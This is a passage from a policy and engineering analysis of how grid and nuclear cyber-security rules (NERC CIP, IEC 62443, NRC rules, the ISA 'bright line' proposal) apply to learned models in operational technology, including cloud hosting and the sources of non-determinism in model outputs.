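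The word "make" is also unclear when a model only recommends an action. ERCOT has suggested that a language model could recommend disconnecting customers in a grid emergency. If a dispatcher decides, the model has not made the decision. But a dispatcher with thirty seconds to respond may realistically have to accept the recommendation. The agencies also tell owners to limit, not forbid, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

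CNSC, ONR and NRC base their reservations on the consequences of failure, not the type of model. They write that in some applications these consequences may be so serious that using AI would be "very challenging to justify". They expect that engineers may in time develop ways to verify AI for these uses, but would want a clear demonstration first. An operator can therefore always apply, but is unlikely to succeed until such methods exist. IEC 61508 has a narrower exclusion, advising against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

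### The "bright line" proposal

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a more definite exclusion. This April briefing presents research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and its cybersecurity alliance convened a working group to support him, which included staff of the equipment suppliers ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, along with people from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. An ISA committee helps write IEC 62443, but the briefing is not part of that series, and ISA states that the briefing does not reflect an official position.

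The group's "bright line" marks the point beyond which no fully autonomous generative AI is acceptable. In the most critical systems, a person must act as "command broker" and decide on every action that a generative model suggests. Other machine learning faces far fewer restrictions:

| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: safety-related nuclear equipment, high-impact BES Cyber Systems | May guide the operator but take no action itself | May control equipment in a closed loop |
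| Middle: other nuclear equipment important to safety, medium-impact systems | May propose actions for the operator to decide on | May act autonomously |
| Lowest: the rest of a nuclear plant, low-impact systems | May take limited actions itself | May act autonomously |

The group separates the highest level from the middle one, but the permissions for the two barely differ. Generative AI needs a human decision at both and is allowed some autonomy only at the lowest level. Following the table would in effect keep autonomous generative AI out of medium-impact grid systems as well.

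The group bases the distinction on determinism. It considers generative models unacceptable for autonomous action because the same input can produce a different response each time, but considers other machine learning testable because it can be deterministic.

The briefing also describes an earlier version of this problem, which arose in the 1990s when nuclear engineers began to replace analogue circuits with digital controllers. They wanted to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but the programs were too long; some engineers put the limit at about 20,000 lines of code. For certain systems whose failure would have extreme consequences, they put a simple logic device around the complicated controller and tested that device completely. Nuclear plants also argued in their licence applications for performance testing in place of formal proof,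 and the NRC approved the upgrades. Supporters of exclusions can cite the protective device as a precedent for strictness, while opponents can reply that the NRC has already accepted safety software that nobody could formally prove correct.

The case for letting other machine learning into the most critical systems is weak. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still give a wrong answer to a new one. The briefing also contradicts itself, because its table allows machine learning to control safety-related nuclear equipment but its text recommends restricting any AI that supports or controls such equipment. It describes machine-learning systems that already trip reactors without an operator, although an NRC spokesman said a few months earlier that the agency had received no applications to use AI in safety-related roles. The group may be using "machine learning" loosely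 to include ordinary digital controllers.

Even the group's own fictional example of a failure involves a technology it would allow. Jim manages electric vehicle charging for a distribution company. His assistant advises him on how much power a charging station may draw, using a forecast from a support vector machine, an established, non-generative type of learned model. The forecast is wrong, but Jim, the command broker, has no reason to doubt it and accepts it, and the overloaded line disconnects. The bright line would not have prevented this failure. The group concludes that software checks against live grid data would have helped. Such checks would be an added requirement on an ordinary model.

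The group has a better argument for making the line binding. In another of its scenarios, grid operators come to depend on a useful AI tool and finally let it operate circuit breakers because it has proved faster and less prone to error than they are. None of these steps looks reckless on its own. A company can relax its own policy at any time, but a limit in regulations would still apply after operators became comfortable with the tool. The group therefore asks regulators to codify the line, and adds that companies hesitate to invest without regulatory guidance. Its members also have a commercial interest in this rule, since most control system suppliers already offer AI products and the line permits many of them.

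### No binding rule so far

None of these four documents appears to have led to a binding rule on learned models in OT by December 2026. The proposed grid standards that come closest in name treat data centres as customers that draw large amounts of power. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC submitted the proposals to federal regulators in November. The drafts cover computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. They do not cover the demand forecast in a utility's control room.

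The NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026, according to Patel (2026) in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal aimed to modernise licensing in general. In November, the agency was still writing of potential updates to its AI guidance.

### Would voluntary guidance change anything?

Critics of the additions can argue that companies will follow voluntary advice when it is cheap and ignore it otherwise. Adoption is moving faster than rule-making. Almost all of the 94 US reactors received an offer this year to integrate AI into their operations, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). In August, the company Atomic Canyon launched a virtual assistant for the nuclear industry. These figures do not show that plants are ignoring the advice.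 An assistant that answers staff questions would usually count as a low-consequence use, where the three regulators allow the most flexibility, unless staff used it to plan work on safety systems.

Defenders of voluntary guidance can reply that it often gains force indirectly. A utility can copy the security agencies' list into a purchase contract, as plant owners do with IEC 62443. A nuclear operator must already show its regulator that it controls its risks, and an inspector who has read the three-regulator paper can ask to see the gap analysis. British employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and an employer will find it harder to claim not to know about a precaution that the national cyber agency has published.

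This reply works only where a broader duty already exists, as in British safety law and nuclear licensing. Under the CIP standards, ignoring the security agencies' advice on drift would not in itself be a violation. A utility would follow that advice by choice, or because a customer, insurer or state regulator insisted.

Supporters of guidance also say that binding rules are too slow for a technology that changes this quickly. The nuclear regulators thought AI standards for their industry were unlikely to be available soon, and the security agencies found that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing. Supporters have a point, since a detailed rule written around the models of 2024 would already look dated. But the process can move quickly when FERC wants it to. FERC ordered standards for data centres in July 2026, and NERC filed its proposals in November. Deciding what a rule on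 learned models should require may take longer.

Even binding rules would have limited reach. The bright-line group points out that sector regulations usually apply to the companies that own the equipment, not to its suppliers, and that only a few of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States have a regulator that could enforce a bright line.

### What exclusions could cost

The main objection to exclusions is that they could make plants and grids less safe. The three nuclear regulators expect AI to analyse far more data than conventional methods can, and to take over some dangerous work. In their example, an AI system could reduce workers' radiation dose by handling radioactive material in a glove box, a sealed container that workers reach into through built-in gloves. It might damage the container, but the regulators think this risk could be negligible compared with the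 benefit. ERCOT expects decision-support tools to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. A rule that required learned models to be perfect would exclude both uses, even if the alternative were a tired person or an older device that makes more mistakes.

Most of these gains would remain under the exclusions. ERCOT's tools advise a person, which none of the four documents would forbid. The glove-box system acts by itself, but the regulators would judge it by the consequences of failure, which are small. The serious losses would come in dangerous uses that are too fast for a person, such as a learned relay that detects a live wire on dry ground, which would lose most of its value if a person had to approve each disconnection.

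In those cases, supporters of exclusion can question whether anyone has measured the gain properly, because a model's benefits tend to appear early and often, while its worst failure may be too rare to show up in a trial. Suppose a utility installs learned relays on all its lines, and in the first year they catch 18 of the 20 faults that ordinary relays would have missed and wrongly disconnect three healthy lines. Because every relay runs the same model, an unusual condition, such as smoke from a large wildfire, might make hundreds of them disconnect healthy lines in the same hour, and the utility could wait decades to find out. The three regulators raise the same concern about an AI system installed at several reactors, where one fault could affect them all.

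Exclusion need not be permanent, but its supporters disagree about what should end it. Exclusions based on reliability, like the security agencies' advice on language models, should loosen as the models become more reliable. The bright-line group objects to variable responses, so it would still exclude a model that made very few errors but answered differently each time. The nuclear regulators would ask for a verification method for any model.

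Both the additions and the exclusions depend on a person who notices mistakes. The security agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and that reliance on AI can erode their manual skills, and the nuclear regulators warn of complacency. If both are right, operators may catch fewer errors each year as the model improves and they get out of practice. Training and regular manual operation would slow this decline. Conventional limits on the model's output do not depend on anyone's attention, which is a reason to prefer them wherever engineers can define a safe range.

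People who think the existing rules are enough, people who want additions and people who want exclusions disagree on six main points:

- How many learned models the existing rules reach. Technology-neutral wording may cover every model in principle, but a forecasting tool on a vendor's server may fall outside the categories that trigger the rules.
- What makes a component predictable. The bright-line group trusts a model that gives the same output each time, while others want to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tested.
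- Whether change control works when a vendor replaces the weights and leaves the software as it was.
- Who must notice that conditions have moved away from the training data, and whether monitoring can catch this before the model does harm.
- Whether any evidence available today could justify a certificate for a learned model in a safety function, or whether that has to wait for new methods of verification.
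- How much the trials and incidents so far can settle, given that companies have tried few learned models in the most critical roles.

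## Which learned models the rules reach

A rule about passwords or patches can protect a learned model only if it applies to the computer the model runs on. The CIP standards, IEC 62443 and the American nuclear rules each have their own test for this. The tests depend on what a component can affect, how fast, and which network it sits on, not on whether it learned its behaviour from data. Supporters of the existing rules can cite this as an advantage, since training a component does not by itself exempt it. However, a model can have a large influence on a grid and still fall outside the rules.

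### The 15-minute test

The CIP definitions start with the Cyber Asset, a programmable electronic device together with its hardware, software and data. A weight file on a control centre server is data in such a device, so it is part of the Cyber Asset, as is the program that loads it.

A Cyber Asset is a BES Cyber Asset if losing or misusing it would, "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation", harm facilities, systems or equipment that the bulk electric system needs to run reliably. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), a staff report on a year of audits, reproduces this definition from NERC's glossary. A company may not discount the harm because another power station or line could take over. The company then groups the BES Cyber Assets that perform a reliability task together into a BES Cyber System.

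The 15 minutes run from the moment the computer does the wrong thing or fails to act. Suppose the imaginary control centre has not yet retrained its model for the new data centres. At 8 a.m. the model forecasts 55,600 MW for an evening when demand will reach 57,950 MW. Dispatchers start too few power stations, and the shortage appears at 6 p.m. Because that is ten hours after the error, the forecasting server is almost certainly not a BES Cyber Asset, even though the error contributed to a serious event.

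A time limit makes sense because, given ten hours, dispatchers can notice that demand is exceeding the forecast and call on reserves or buy power from neighbours. Without a limit, nearly every computer that could eventually affect the grid would count, including those running weather feeds, maintenance databases and much of the office network.

But the limit also leaves out a kind of security problem the CIP standards exist to prevent. If an intruder altered the weights so that forecasts for hot days came out a little low, dispatchers might take weeks to notice the pattern. Unless the server came under the standards for some other reason, they would not have required the company to control who could change the weights.

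### Impact ratings and the forecasting model

The company next rates each BES Cyber System as high, medium or low impact, using criteria in the standard CIP-002-5.1a. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional organisations that audit for NERC, summarises the ratings in *CIP low impact from the ground up*. Major control centres rate high. Other large control centres, large substations and large generators rate medium, and all other applicable equipment rates low. Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact, according to FERC (2026), and these face far fewer requirements.

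The criteria depend on the grid equipment behind the computer, not on the kind of software it runs. For example, a control centre that operates generators rates medium if their combined capacity reached 1,500 MW within one interconnection (a large synchronised grid) during the previous 12 months. NERC has proposed a later version, CIP-002-8, that would change the definition of a control centre and revise a points-based criterion for transmission control centres (Federal Register, 2026), but neither change concerns learned models.

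Some computers come under the standards because of the network they are on. A company must draw an electronic security perimeter, a logical boundary with controlled entry points, around its more important systems. Any other computer on the network inside it is a Protected Cyber Asset, which FERC's staff describe as working within the same logical network as a BES Cyber Asset without being one. An intruder who got into such a computer would already be past the firewall. It therefore takes the rating of the highest-rated system inside the perimeter.

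Under these definitions, the load forecast has a different status in each of the following installations. Each status follows from the wording, though an auditor could read a borderline case differently.

| How the forecast runs | BES Cyber Asset? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| On an office server; dispatchers read it a day ahead | Almost certainly not | The company chooses its own protection |
| On a server inside a high-impact security perimeter; dispatchers read it a day ahead | No | The server needs high-impact protection as a Protected Cyber Asset |
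| In the control centre; software adjusts power stations from it every five minutes | Yes | Protection follows the centre's rating |
| In the control centre; software orders slow power stations to start hours ahead, without human approval | Probably not | Protection depends on the server's network |
| In a vendor's cloud; dispatchers read it a day ahead | Almost certainly not | The vendor has no CIP duties |
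| In a vendor's cloud; software adjusts power stations every five minutes | Yes | Workable at low impact; at medium or high, the company cannot currently show compliance |

A conventional fallback of the kind the security agencies recommend would probably not put a model outside the scope of the rules if the model is part of the software that adjusts power stations' output every five minutes. Someone who misused the model could change the stations' output before anyone switched to the fallback.

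The rules can cover a model that only advises a person and leave out one that acts on its own. Software that orders slow power stations to start acts without a person, but the consequences take hours to arrive. A language model could instead advise a dispatcher on which customers to disconnect in an emergency, as ERCOT has suggested. The dispatcher would make the decision, but following wrong advice would cut off customers' power within minutes. The definition of a BES Cyber Asset does not say who or what has to act, so a company would have good reason to treat the emergency adviser as one. The nuclear regulators and the bright-line group look at autonomy and would be more worried about the software that starts power stations.

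### Models in a vendor's cloud

FERC's audit staff found that the CIP standards in force "simply do not contemplate" cloud services, because their drafters assumed companies kept their systems on their own premises.

The obstacles to compliance in the cloud are practical. CIP-004-7, the standard on personnel, requires a company to assess the risk posed by people with access, but a utility may be unable to confirm identity and background checks on a cloud provider's employees. The baseline record of installed software is hard to keep because providers often withhold those details for commercial reasons. A provider is also unlikely to let a customer test its machines for weaknesses. FERC's staff concluded that companies using the cloud for these purposes probably cannot demonstrate compliance at present, and told owners of high- and medium-impact systems to keep checking that no component is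 in the cloud.

Low-impact owners can use the cloud because they have fewer requirements to meet, but they can lose this option without changing their software. Suppose a company uses a learned controller in a vendor's cloud to run solar farms and batteries totalling 1,400 MW, and its control centre is rated low impact. Connecting another 150 MW of batteries brings the total to 1,550 MW, which makes the centre medium impact, and the company can no longer show that the controller complies. Small plants also count toward the total. FERC's auditors found companies operating more than 500 small resources, with over 1,700 MVA of capacity in a single interconnection, and some companies had left such resources out of their calculations.

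A vendor's assurance of compliance does not guarantee that a utility will pass an audit. Some vendors advertised cloud services as CIP compliant when the services met only one standard, on restricting physical access, and their customers failed audits on other standards. These cases involved door-access and login systems rather than learned models, but a utility that buys a cloud forecasting or control service would face the same problem if the service fell within the definitions.

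The utility also stays responsible for any work it contracts out. FERC's staff described a company that had contracted out most of its compliance programme and never checked the work. In another case, a contractor had not reviewed the firewall rules as agreed, which left unnecessary connections open. So when a learned model is in scope, the contract has to impose the duties that the standards do not place on the vendor.

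### What auditors found in 2026

FERC's staff published their next lessons on October 13, 2026, from audits in the fiscal year that ended in September. One of the three was about AI, which the staff call super intelligence. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that AI tools are increasingly embedded in the networks that the CIP standards protect. The audited companies generally had them under control but handled the tools' access differently. The staff's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*.

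The staff linked the finding to three requirements of CIP-004-7. R4 requires a company to authorise each person's access according to need and to check the authorisations regularly. R5 requires it to remove access promptly when someone leaves or changes jobs. R6 applies similar duties to BES Cyber System Information, which is information, such as a network diagram with addresses, that could help someone break into a BES Cyber System.

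All three are written for a person who requests access, receives it and eventually gives it up. An AI assistant complicates this because it can fetch things on a person's behalf. Suppose an assistant's account can read a utility's whole document store. A maintenance engineer asks how a relay connects to the control centre, and the assistant answers from a network diagram that the engineer has no permission to open. The company's records for both are in order, but the engineer now has the information. One company might prevent this by giving the assistant only the permissions of whoever is asking, and another by keeping protected documents away from it altogether. Both could say that they control access.

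This lesson concerns what people and tools can reach, so it does not settle whether a learned model is itself a BES Cyber Asset. The tools FERC's staff name are general-purpose assistants, which are very different from a load forecast or a learned relay. The audits are also non-public and cover only several companies, so "generally controlled" is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The report creates no new standard, so the existing requirements still apply.

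The other two lessons are about equipment that companies had failed to classify. FERC did not blame AI for these failures, but they matter for learned controllers. In the first, new solar, wind or battery plants began commercial operation before their owners had assessed them under CIP-002. One company ran above the threshold for more than a year before registering with NERC. In the second, a parent company or shared contractor monitored and controlled several generator operators' plants from a single control centre. Each operator rated its own systems low, but together the plants met the medium criteria.

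A vendor that runs many small plants with one learned controller could create the same situation. If it controlled 100 MW of batteries for each of 20 owners from one place, it would be operating 2,000 MW, but each owner might still rate its own part low. Only someone who looked at the whole arrangement would see that the total had passed 1,500 MW.

### How much technology lies outside the stricter ratings

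The distinction between low impact and the higher ratings matters because many systems fall below the higher ratings. In 2025, NERC reviewed the CIP standards against emerging risks, including AI and cloud use (Buchanan, 2026, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*). The resulting report, NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026), concludes that the "bulk" of the OT behind generation, transmission and the balancing of supply and demand now lies outside medium- and high-impact coverage. The stricter protections apply to a smaller share of grid assets than they did ten years ago, and that share is still shrinking.

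One cause is the spread of solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which are smaller and more numerous than the power stations they replace. Outside companies connect to many of them remotely for control, maintenance or monitoring. NERC's data collections indicated that a large portion of existing generation, and perhaps nearly all new generation, allows remote access. Some of the firms that use this access are not registered with NERC.

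The roadmap gives no percentage to support "bulk", and Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, used a milder phrase, "a growing portion", in a statement that the American Public Power Association published. Counting equipment also overstates the loss of protection, because one high-impact control centre can direct tens of thousands of megawatts. The main computers of the largest grid operators remain under the strictest rules. But there are now more smaller sites where a company can install a learned controller with few or no CIP duties.

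Adoption seems to be heading towards those sites. NERC finds cloud systems spreading mainly in data analysis, AI, security tools, distribution networks, and the control of solar, wind and battery plants. Distribution networks are local lines, which mostly fall outside the bulk electric system. Jim, the fictional vehicle-charging manager whose learned forecast overloaded a line, works for a distribution company, so his tool would probably have no CIP rating.

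NERC's main recommendations are to require multi-factor authentication, improve basic security practices and protect communications that cross public networks. It also wants to raise the priority of its project on cloud services. None of the recommendations in the roadmap's executive summary is specific to AI. A utility with a learned controller at a low-impact site would benefit from more secure logins, but so would one running any other software.

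In 2026, FERC approved CIP-003-11, a revised standard for low-impact systems. It adds controls to authenticate remote users and protect their login information, because attackers could cause a large disturbance by striking many small sites at once. The same reasoning applies to a learned controller that one vendor runs at hundreds of sites, but it covers only the risk of attack.

### Zones and components in IEC 62443

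A plant owner who follows IEC 62443 decides what the rules cover by defining the "system under consideration." The part on risk assessment, IEC 62443-3-2, also calls for an initial estimate of the worst consequences of an attack. The owner then divides the system into zones and conduits. The standard recommends separating control equipment from business computers, and safety equipment from other control equipment. It also recommends separate treatment for wireless devices, temporary connections and anything that connects through an outside network. If the initial risk is too high, a more detailed assessment sets the target security level for each zone.

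This process has no equivalent of the 15-minute limit. The series covers whatever can influence the safe, secure and reliable operation of an industrial process, and a day-ahead demand forecast clearly can. A grid operator following the standard would probably put the forecasting server in its own zone, with one conduit for incoming weather data and another to the dispatchers' screens. It would give the weight file a security level matching the damage a false forecast could do.

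IEC 62443 has a broad scope, but the owner draws the boundary and outsiders rarely check it. An owner who regards the forecast as business software can leave it out, and nobody will object unless a contract or a law requires the standard. Under the CIP standards, by contrast, an auditor can challenge a company's list of BES Cyber Assets. In practice, a careful owner using IEC 62443 may protect a model that the CIP standards don't cover better than those standards would require, while a careless owner may not protect it at all.

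IEC 62443-4-2 sorts individual products, which it calls components, into four types: software applications, embedded devices such as plant controllers, host devices such as servers, and network devices such as firewalls. Each type has its own requirements in addition to a common set. A learned model is not a separate type, so it would be classed with the product that contains it. A forecasting program with its weights would be a software application on a host device, and a small vibration model built into a pump controller would be part of an embedded device. This works for most purposes, since the requirements on access and integrity can apply to the whole product, including the weights. But a buyer cannot tell from the type whether a product contains a learned model, which is why the security agencies want vendors to disclose it.

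A cloud forecast is harder to fit into the series, which divides duties among the owner, the firms that integrate and maintain the system, and the suppliers of its products. A vendor that trains the model, hosts it and sends the plant only its outputs combines parts of all these roles. In 2025 the IEC published IEC PAS 62443-1-6, which explains how to apply the series to the industrial internet of things (networked industrial sensors and controllers) and to functions that run in the cloud. An owner can use it as a basis for analyzing a vendor's cloud forecast together with the equipment on site. The CIP standards still lack such a basis.

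The document is a publicly available specification, which the IEC issues with less consensus than an international standard requires and must later convert or withdraw.

### Critical digital assets in nuclear plants

The NRC's cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.54, covers American nuclear plants, and equipment protected under it is exempt from the CIP standards. The rule defines its scope by function. A licensee must protect the digital systems and networks associated with safety, physical security and emergency preparedness, as well as support systems whose compromise would harm any of those functions.

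Under NRC guidance, the licensee first lists the plant's systems and identifies the critical ones, which perform the protected functions, support them or offer an attacker a path to them. It then checks each critical system for digital devices. A device that plays a role in a protected function, or whose compromise could harm one, is a critical digital asset, and the licensee must protect it with the controls in its cyber security plan.

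This category is much wider than "safety-related". A learned model that monitors a turbine-hall pump for vibration would normally not be safety-related. But if the pump feeds the steam generators, losing it can force the reactor to shut down, and in 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that the cyber rule covers turbine-side equipment with a connection to radiological safety. If the model can stop the pump, the licensee should expect to treat the model's computer as a critical digital asset. The plant would then have to protect the model from tampering, but would not have to verify its answers as it would for safety-related software.

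The case for coverage is weaker if the model only sends an engineer a message recommending an inspection, because the pump keeps running whatever the model's output is. An attacker who suppressed the warnings could still let a bearing fail, so a cautious licensee might count the model as a support system. The rule has no time limit that would exclude it, but it is unclear how direct the harm must be.

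Network design also limits what a learned model can control. Plants typically isolate their most important digital systems behind a data diode, a device that physically lets data out but not in. A vendor's cloud model can receive pump readings through the diode and email advice to staff, but it cannot send the pump a command. This nearly rules out closed-loop control of critical functions from the cloud, even without a rule about learned models, though an engineer could still act on bad advice from the model.

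The NRC issued a research solicitation on the cyber security of AI in 2026, so it evidently wants to know more about how attacks on AI systems differ from attacks on ordinary software. The rule's wording would accommodate new findings fairly easily, because licensees already have to analyse each system by what could happen if it were compromised.

### Function, location and host

Coverage is best decided by a model's function, since the damage a model can do depends on what people and machines do with its output. The nuclear cyber rule follows this principle most closely. The CIP standards follow it only for harm that arrives quickly, so they suit relays and automatic controls better than forecasts. A longer time limit would cover more forecasts but would also apply demanding controls to many ordinary office systems. A less burdensome change would be to protect the integrity of a short list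 of slow but influential tools, such as the day-ahead forecast, without applying every BES Cyber System requirement to them.

A test based on function also needs repeating when the function changes. Ampyx Cyber argues that a utility should reopen its CIP-002 classification when an AI tool gains permissions or connections, or loses a human approval step. For example, a utility might approve an assistant that can only read grid data, and a vendor update might later allow it to submit switching orders. The utility's list would then be out of date. This recommendation is the consultancy's own extension of the 2026 audit lessons, but the audited company that waited more than a year to register its new generation shows how long an outdated classification can last.

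A model's location does not reliably show how much harm it can do. If a utility moves its day-ahead forecast from a server inside the security perimeter to one in the office, the CIP controls no longer apply to that server, but dispatchers rely on the forecast as much as before. The move may still improve security, because each extra program inside the perimeter gives an intruder another way to reach the control systems. A single rating has to cover both the risk the server poses to neighbouring systems and the need to protect the forecast. After the move, the perimeter protects the neighbouring systems from the server, but nothing in the standards protects the forecast.

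Hosting decides the outcome mainly when a model controls equipment quickly at a medium- or high-impact site. There the CIP standards effectively exclude cloud models because of where they run, not because they are learned. A conventional program in the same cloud would fail the same audit, and the utility could run the identical model on its own server if it met the controls. CIP does not cover slow advisory models, wherever they are hosted.

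The rules on hosting are changing slowly. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards that support virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several separate virtual computers. The revised standards take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC has a separate drafting project for cloud services, so the virtualization standards evidently do not settle the rules for cloud hosting. On December 1, 2026, the Department of Energy published a cloud security profile for the energy sector. It is voluntary and mentions the CIP standards once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*. Until NERC finishes its project and FERC approves the result, a utility can follow the profile in full and still be unable to pass an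 audit with a medium-impact controller in the cloud.

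## Non-determinism and what the rules mean by predictable behaviour

A rule that applies to a learned model may require the model to behave predictably. The bright-line group took this to mean that the model gives the same answer each time. But engineers use "non-deterministic" for at least four different properties, and a rule that excludes one may allow the others.

| Property | Example | What removes it |
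|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A language model picks its next word partly at random | Always taking the likeliest word |
| Numerical variation | The same request gives a different answer on another chip or a busier server | Doing the arithmetic in a fixed order |
| Training variation | Two networks fitted to the same records give different forecasts | Freezing one network and using only that one |
| Unpredictability on untested inputs | A frozen relay model reacts wrongly to a current nobody tried | Tests or proofs that cover every input |

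Only sampling and numerical variation are non-determinism in the strict sense, which is getting different outputs from the same input and the same model.

### Sampling and rounding

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the program always pick the top-scoring token. Fixing the seed, the starting point of the random number sequence, also makes the picks repeatable. But seeding does not prevent differences in the arithmetic, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026).

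In tests described in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), nearly every run gave a new answer at a temperature of 0.7. At temperature 0, about 24% of runs of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini still gave distinct outputs, as did about 9% of runs of Meta's llama3.1-8b.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

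The chips that run large models (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, and the software chooses the fastest split. A server usually handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest split can depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason users see different answers. The company's researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the chip add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

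Running a prompt in a different batch does not always change the answer. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), engineers ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight changed the text, starting at token 58.

Changing the chip has a larger effect than repeating a run on the same chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small language models at temperature 0 on three types of Nvidia chip, using four sets of maths and science questions (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*). Depending on the model and the question set, at least two of the chips produced different text from each other for 31% to 100% of the questions. Repeated runs on the same chip differed in 0% to 25% of comparisons.

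Cooper and colleagues also explain that a rounding difference changes a token only if the gap between the two highest scores is smaller than the shift from rounding. That is rare at any one position, but the chance of at least one change grows with the length of the answer. If the chance of a change is 1 in 1,000 per token, a 50-token answer has about a 5% chance of changing somewhere, and a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance. A one-line recommendation to a dispatcher is therefore much more repeatable than a long chain of reasoning.

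Cooper and colleagues also found a source of variation unrelated to chips. One model's standard template inserted the current date into every prompt, so tests that ran past midnight compared answers to slightly different prompts. A utility that reruns a model to reproduce an old recommendation for an investigator could make the same mistake.

Many of these differences are only in the wording, but some change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across the 12, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of only 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or fewer than three problems. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The variation nearly vanished when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead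 of 16-bit ones for the arithmetic.

The program that runs a model can affect its results more than the chip does. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran identical weights on five such programs and a reference version, with one request at a time and temperature 0. On 1,319 school-level maths questions, one model scored 78.5% with the reference version and 61.9% with the program Ollama. They attribute such gaps partly to default settings, which a user can correct, and partly to rounding. If an owner tests a model on one program and installs it on another, the test results may not hold for the installed system.

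Making outputs repeatable slows the computation. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, a batch of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the fixed order of addition. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a case in which a program's deterministic mode cut its output by up to 52%. Cooper and colleagues' method is 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier remedy and removed the differences between chips almost completely. A utility can choose to accept the slowdown if it runs its own server, but usually can't if it uses a vendor's cloud. *GYROval* (2026) quotes documentation in which Anthropic warns customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

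Models that output a number are much steadier than models that generate text, because a small rounding difference stays small instead of changing which word comes next. *TinyCast* (2026) describes a small forecasting model whose error scores changed only in the third decimal place when its developers switched number formats. The on-device version uses whole-number arithmetic and gave identical results after every restart. Rounding could still matter for a learned relay that trips when its output passes 0.5, but only if the output was already extremely close to that threshold.

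### Repeatable and still wrong

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) notes that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". Suppose a utility tests a frozen relay model on 10,000 recorded waveforms and repeats the whole test 100 times, with the same result each time. A farmer then starts an old welding machine near the line. The model classifies the current as a fault and disconnects the line, and it would do so every time it received the same input. The 99 repeat tests could not have revealed this error because they used the same waveforms as the first.

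Most models have too many possible inputs to test them all. Ten sensors with 100 possible readings each have 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years to test at a million tests a second. Conventional programs have the same problem, but a reviewer can read their rules. If a program trips the reactor whenever pressure exceeds 160 bar, the reviewer knows what will happen at 161 bar and at 400 bar without testing either. The reviewer can't read such a rule from a model's million weights. Statistical testing can estimate how often the model will be wrong, but it can't identify which untested inputs will cause the errors.

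This weakens the bright-line group's distinction between generative AI and other machine learning. With temperature 0 and a fixed order of arithmetic, a language model becomes as repeatable as the forecasting model that misled the fictional Jim. If the group's concern were repeatability, it would have to let that language model control equipment too. Its members would probably still refuse, reasonably, because the model could invent information.

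Training variation is a separate matter because it concerns differences between two models. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same records end with different weights, though average accuracy tends to change little. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports results from training a network five times on temperature records from electricity transformers. At the longest forecasting range, the average error was 0.468, with a standard deviation of 0.013, or about 3% of the average.

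Individual answers can change much more than the average. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares classifiers of similar accuracy that differ in the random choices made during training. For up to about half of the test cases, at least one model gave a conflicting answer. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), companies call this "churn" and try to reduce it because it disrupts systems built around the earlier model. A grid operator that replaced its forecasting model with an equally accurate one could get different forecasts for particular days, such as the hottest of the year.

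### Fail states and valid inputs in IEC 62443

IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), better known as IEC 62443-3-3, sets security requirements for whole control systems. Its "deterministic output" requirement is that the system be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack makes normal operation impossible. Despite its title, this requirement does not rule out a model whose answers vary.

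Part 4-2 applies the requirement to individual products. In the edition published by ISA (2018), an owner can choose among four responses. For a learned controller that adjusts the water valve on a boiler, they would work like this:

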